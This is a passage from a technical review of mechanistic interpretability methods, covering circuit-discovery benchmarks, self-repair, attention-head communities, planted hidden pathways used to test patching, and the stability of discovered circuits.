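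Pustovit also steered towards a formal style while the model answered 200 questions using facts from the same cache. Accuracy stayed at about 73% up to a steering strength of 0.7, then fell to 67% at 1.0 and 40.5% at 2.0. At 2.0, the strength that worked best for coding style, the model lost nearly half of its correct answers.

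## Tests of whether the interventions measure what they claim

An experimenter who replaces a state can measure how much the output changes, but has to infer what the component does in ordinary runs. That inference can be wrong even if the code works perfectly. The choice of corruption or metric can mislead, as can a direction trained to make the intervention succeed or a poor gradient estimate. Researchers have tested the methods more directly, for example by applying them to models whose circuits they already know.

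### Models with known circuits

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains how to build such a model from a program. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns it into weights. Because compiled weights are distributed differently from trained ones, a second step trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation with the same circuit. This second step produced a model that passed the check for only 8 of 30 further programs.

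When a model's circuit is known, researchers can count the errors in a discovered circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about 75% of EAP-IG's errors on 16 such models were missed connections. EAP-IG missed 1.65 connections per model on average, which implies about 0.55 spurious ones. The absence of a connection from a discovered circuit is therefore weaker evidence than its presence.

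It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary models. The test models are tiny, and each has one algorithmic circuit, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. The second step also trains the model so that swapping a component's state between two inputs has the effect the program predicts. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so patching may work better on these models than on others. A method that fails on these models has a serious problem, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a real language model.

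### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four ordinary language models and one model with a known circuit. To score a circuit in an ordinary model, they leave its connections intact and replace everything outside it with values from a counterfactual prompt. With m for the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

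They compute f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarise the results in two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better.

The two scores disagree when a circuit exceeds the full model's logit difference, which can happen if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, higher than the full model's 1, but CMD would be 0.5. For the same set of circuits, CMD can't be much lower than the distance between CPR and 1. EAP-IG scores 1.85 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, so the two scores must come from different circuits.

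For the model with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. These are results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
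| EAP with average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The expected AUROC for random scores is 0.5, so a result of 0.44 suggests that small differences in this column mean little. But 0.28 is surprisingly low for real patching, the method that the others approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and patching measures each connection's effect separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The AND and OR cases show how that can happen. But on GPT-2 small, the same method has the best CMD in the table. So a circuit that reproduces a model's output may differ from the one the model uses, and a benchmark can't check this in an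 ordinary model because the true circuit is unknown.

Counterfactual values generally score better than averages in ordinary models, partly because the benchmark uses counterfactual values to test the circuits.

No single method is currently best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods submitted to the circuit track. Averaging the scores of several methods gave strong CPR results. Another submission did well on CMD by resampling the training prompts and dropping connections whose effect changed sign, but it did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.45 against 0.14). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

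*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its average CMD was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for another method, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, so the scores aren't comparable with those for single connections in the table.

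### Testing hypothesised variables

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find a variable of a proposed algorithm in a hidden state. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. In the best layer, a DAS interchange on the position variable gave the predicted answer in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. DAS was the best of the original methods overall. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries of directions learned without labels, did no better than the state's ordinary coordinates.

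For two-digit addition, the proposed variable represents whether to carry a one. At the best layer, DAS scored only 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. These low scores could mean either that the models don't compute a carry or that they encode it nonlinearly.

In the shared task, adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised the average accuracy for attributes of cities in Llama from 58–75% to 70–84%. Arad and colleagues warn that these functions may compute the variable themselves, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified. A version with fewer learned parameters did about as well, but that doesn't rule out the problem. Repeating the search on a model with random weights would be a more direct check.

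### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can have little effect because other components compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress a name that earlier components already predict, so they lower the correct name's logit less when the name movers are ablated.

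McGrath and colleagues described self-repair as the "Hydra effect" in 2023. Rushing and Nanda then measured it on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They replaced the output of one head in Pythia-1B with its output on another text, and compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

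If removing a head reduces its direct contribution to a logit by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. Measurements over a million tokens found this self-repair for many heads in later layers, and it appeared across model sizes and families. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still tended to lower the logit.

Some compensation happens without a backup component because the final Norm divides the hidden state by its size. If removing a vector makes the state shorter, every remaining contribution to the logits grows.

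Later components can compensate for a removed component, which is called self-repair, so a small effect from removing a component isn't evidence that it does little in the intact model. Path patching can still measure the component's direct contribution because it prevents this compensation by holding later components at their stored values.

A search in the intact model misses backups that stay dormant until the main components are removed, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes those components first, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to raise the correct answer's logit by 3. Removing B alone has no effect, but removing it after A lowers the logit by 3, so B's score is 3. An irrelevant component scores zero. The method recovered the known backup heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 small and found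 backups in eight other models. It can find only backups for the components that the researcher removed.

### Removing a whole community of heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for heads that work together without choosing a task first. The map uses only the weights. If a component writes to the residual stream through the matrix W and a later one reads from it through R, both acting on column vectors, their coupling is

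C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is high if the later component is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes most strongly. For random orientations, C² averages 1/d, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine similarity between one's output direction and the other's input direction. The map shows which components could communicate, but not whether they do so on a given text.

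Wang kept the 1,051 most unusual of the 28,512 head-to-head couplings in GPT-2 small, comparing each with others of the same kind and layer distance. A standard algorithm then grouped the connected heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five leading induction heads, which Wang had identified independently by their attention on repeated random text.

Wang tested this community on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Wang replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The control removed as many random heads from outside the community as the whole community contains.

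| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
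| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Removing the five leading induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain in predicting the repeated block over the first. The highest figure is for GPT-Neo, which Wang sets aside because removing random heads did similar damage, and the next highest is 60.8%. A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first. In GPT-2 large, removing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so part of the effect measured there is general damage.

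The low figures for GPT-2 medium and large could have arisen without other heads changing what they were doing. Other induction heads may have been copying all along, or the five that Wang chose may not have been the most important, since they were ranked only by attention weights and not by their effects on the output.

More detailed results for GPT-2 small suggest redundancy among the heads that support induction. Removing the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other supporting heads destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The pattern reverses for the five induction heads and the rest of the community. The losses from removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, more than the 94.7% lost when both were removed. The induction heads depend on the supporting heads, so removing either group can stop most of the copying.

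Wang also used the map to choose two directions to delete from the residual stream at every layer. This removed 82 to 96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random directions removed 3% or less. The loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models lost almost all their ability to predict text. The deletion shows that copying depends on these directions, but the Pythia results don't show that the directions are specific to copying.

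### States that ordinary text doesn't produce

The model produced the state copied from a donor run, but that state may never have occurred alongside the other tokens' states in the receiving run. Averages, partial swaps and large steering vectors can also create states that the model never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) calls these departures from the model's normal states harmless if later layers ignore them, and pernicious if they activate a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't use.

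To find out whether researchers can tell the two apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The simplest kind adds new units to an MLP, each of which computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the MLP's normalised input and u is a chosen direction. They set b above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt, so the unit stays at zero unless an intervention pushes x beyond its usual range. When it fires, it can push the model towards one of the answers. Switching the planted units off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

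Liu and Chen tested whether the distance from a changed state to ordinary states could identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, a planted pathway. The test covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary state had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. A score below 0.5 means that successes through the planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than other successes were.

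Their alternative reruns the patched model and forces every later MLP neuron at the final position to stay within its usual range for ordinary runs with the same answer. Suppose the patch gives a logit difference of 4, the restricted run gives 1, and a typical ordinary difference is 5. The score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, so the patch relied heavily on unusual neuron values. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range.

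It worked much less well when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that first moves the neuron values closer to combinations from ordinary runs did better in most of these cases, but not on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.48.

DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathway when it pushed neurons out of range. Penalising unusual downstream states during training reduced this share to under 5% in GPT-2 small. But DAS still found false successes with the penalty when Liu and Chen prevented it from using the main natural directions.

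It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, when DAS was kept away from the main directions at the final token, about 30% of successful agreement interventions relied on them. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that ordinary patching seldom works by driving single neurons out of range in those models. They don't rule out wrong mechanisms, because the test can miss unusual combinations of values that are each in range.

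*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, flags a patched state as unusual if its Mahalanobis distance from ordinary states exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much the states normally vary in each direction. If the states follow a normal distribution with d dimensions, an ordinary state has a distance of about √d, or 28 for d = 768, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every state. The library also labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, so many patches that work through the normal mechanism would get that label too. Liu and Chen found Mahalanobis distance inconsistent across models and tasks.

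### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing didn't predict which layers are best to edit when changing a fact that a model recalls, even though the layers where tracing finds the largest effect would seem the obvious ones to edit.

One reply is that tracing measures which states carry the fact in the unchanged model, while editing tests where a change to the weights can produce a new answer. Suppose the MLP in block 16 normally adds the vector for "Paris" to the subject's state, and later layers use it. A developer could edit the MLP in block 6 to add the vector for "Rome" minus the vector for "Paris". If the layers in between don't alter this addition, the sum after block 16 contains the vector for "Rome", even though block 6 never stored the fact.

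A strong tracing effect is therefore a poor guide to which weights to edit, but this doesn't show that tracing found the wrong states. A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found a related problem with fine-tuning only the components that a circuit search had marked as important. In experiments with sets of 500 to 4,000 components, small sets left out components that mattered little before training but became important as the model learned. Large sets included them, but training so many components was close to training the whole model. A circuit search run before training identifies the components that matter at that point, which may not be the ones that need to change.

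### Whether another search finds the same circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. It separates variation in the circuit caused by drawing a different sample from variation caused by changing the method, such as the kind of corruption. A common measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 100 connections have 50 in common, the index is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

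*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that Méloux and colleagues found EAP-IG can return substantially different circuits for the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the circuits found with four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from each of several larger datasets. A modified method, CEAP, gave circuits that were more similar across sets than those from EAP-IG and no less faithful. But prompts with different templates activated different circuits, so a larger sample from one template doesn't show how the model handles another wording of the same task. Mixing templates may produce an average circuit that doesn't describe how the model handles any of them.

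Steering vectors computed from a circuit can be more stable than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from two samples of examples, then computed steering vectors from the features in each circuit. The connections had a Jaccard index between samples of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging over many features makes the vector insensitive to which individual connections are in the circuit. This stability is evidence that steering works reliably, but not that a particular connection belongs to the mechanism.

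*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices more widely, including the metric, the replacement values, the circuit size and the prompt wording, always using options from published implementations. Circuits of the same size had an instability score of 0.275, compared with 0.423 for random circuits, so the searches found some common structure. But the circuits agreed in function hardly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. These results come from one model and one task.

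Leaving out uncertain components can make a circuit search more stable. *Certified Circuits* tests 1,000 random deletions of the data and keeps a component only if the search selects it often enough. Across 40 random seeds on image classes, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973. The overlap is high partly because the method removes borderline components, which would otherwise vary between seeds. It doesn't show that the remaining components are the right ones, and the experiment didn't test language models.

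Even a perfectly stable search does not establish which circuit is right if several fit the data. Suppose either of two components, A and B, can produce the answer. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would both reproduce the output, despite having nothing in common. A method that always chose A would have a Jaccard index of 1 but miss B. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

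Individual interventions remain valid when circuits are redundant. If patching component A restores the answer, then A's state was sufficient on the tested prompts, whether or not patching component B would have done the same. Calling A "the" mechanism requires evidence that no other set of components also restores the answer.
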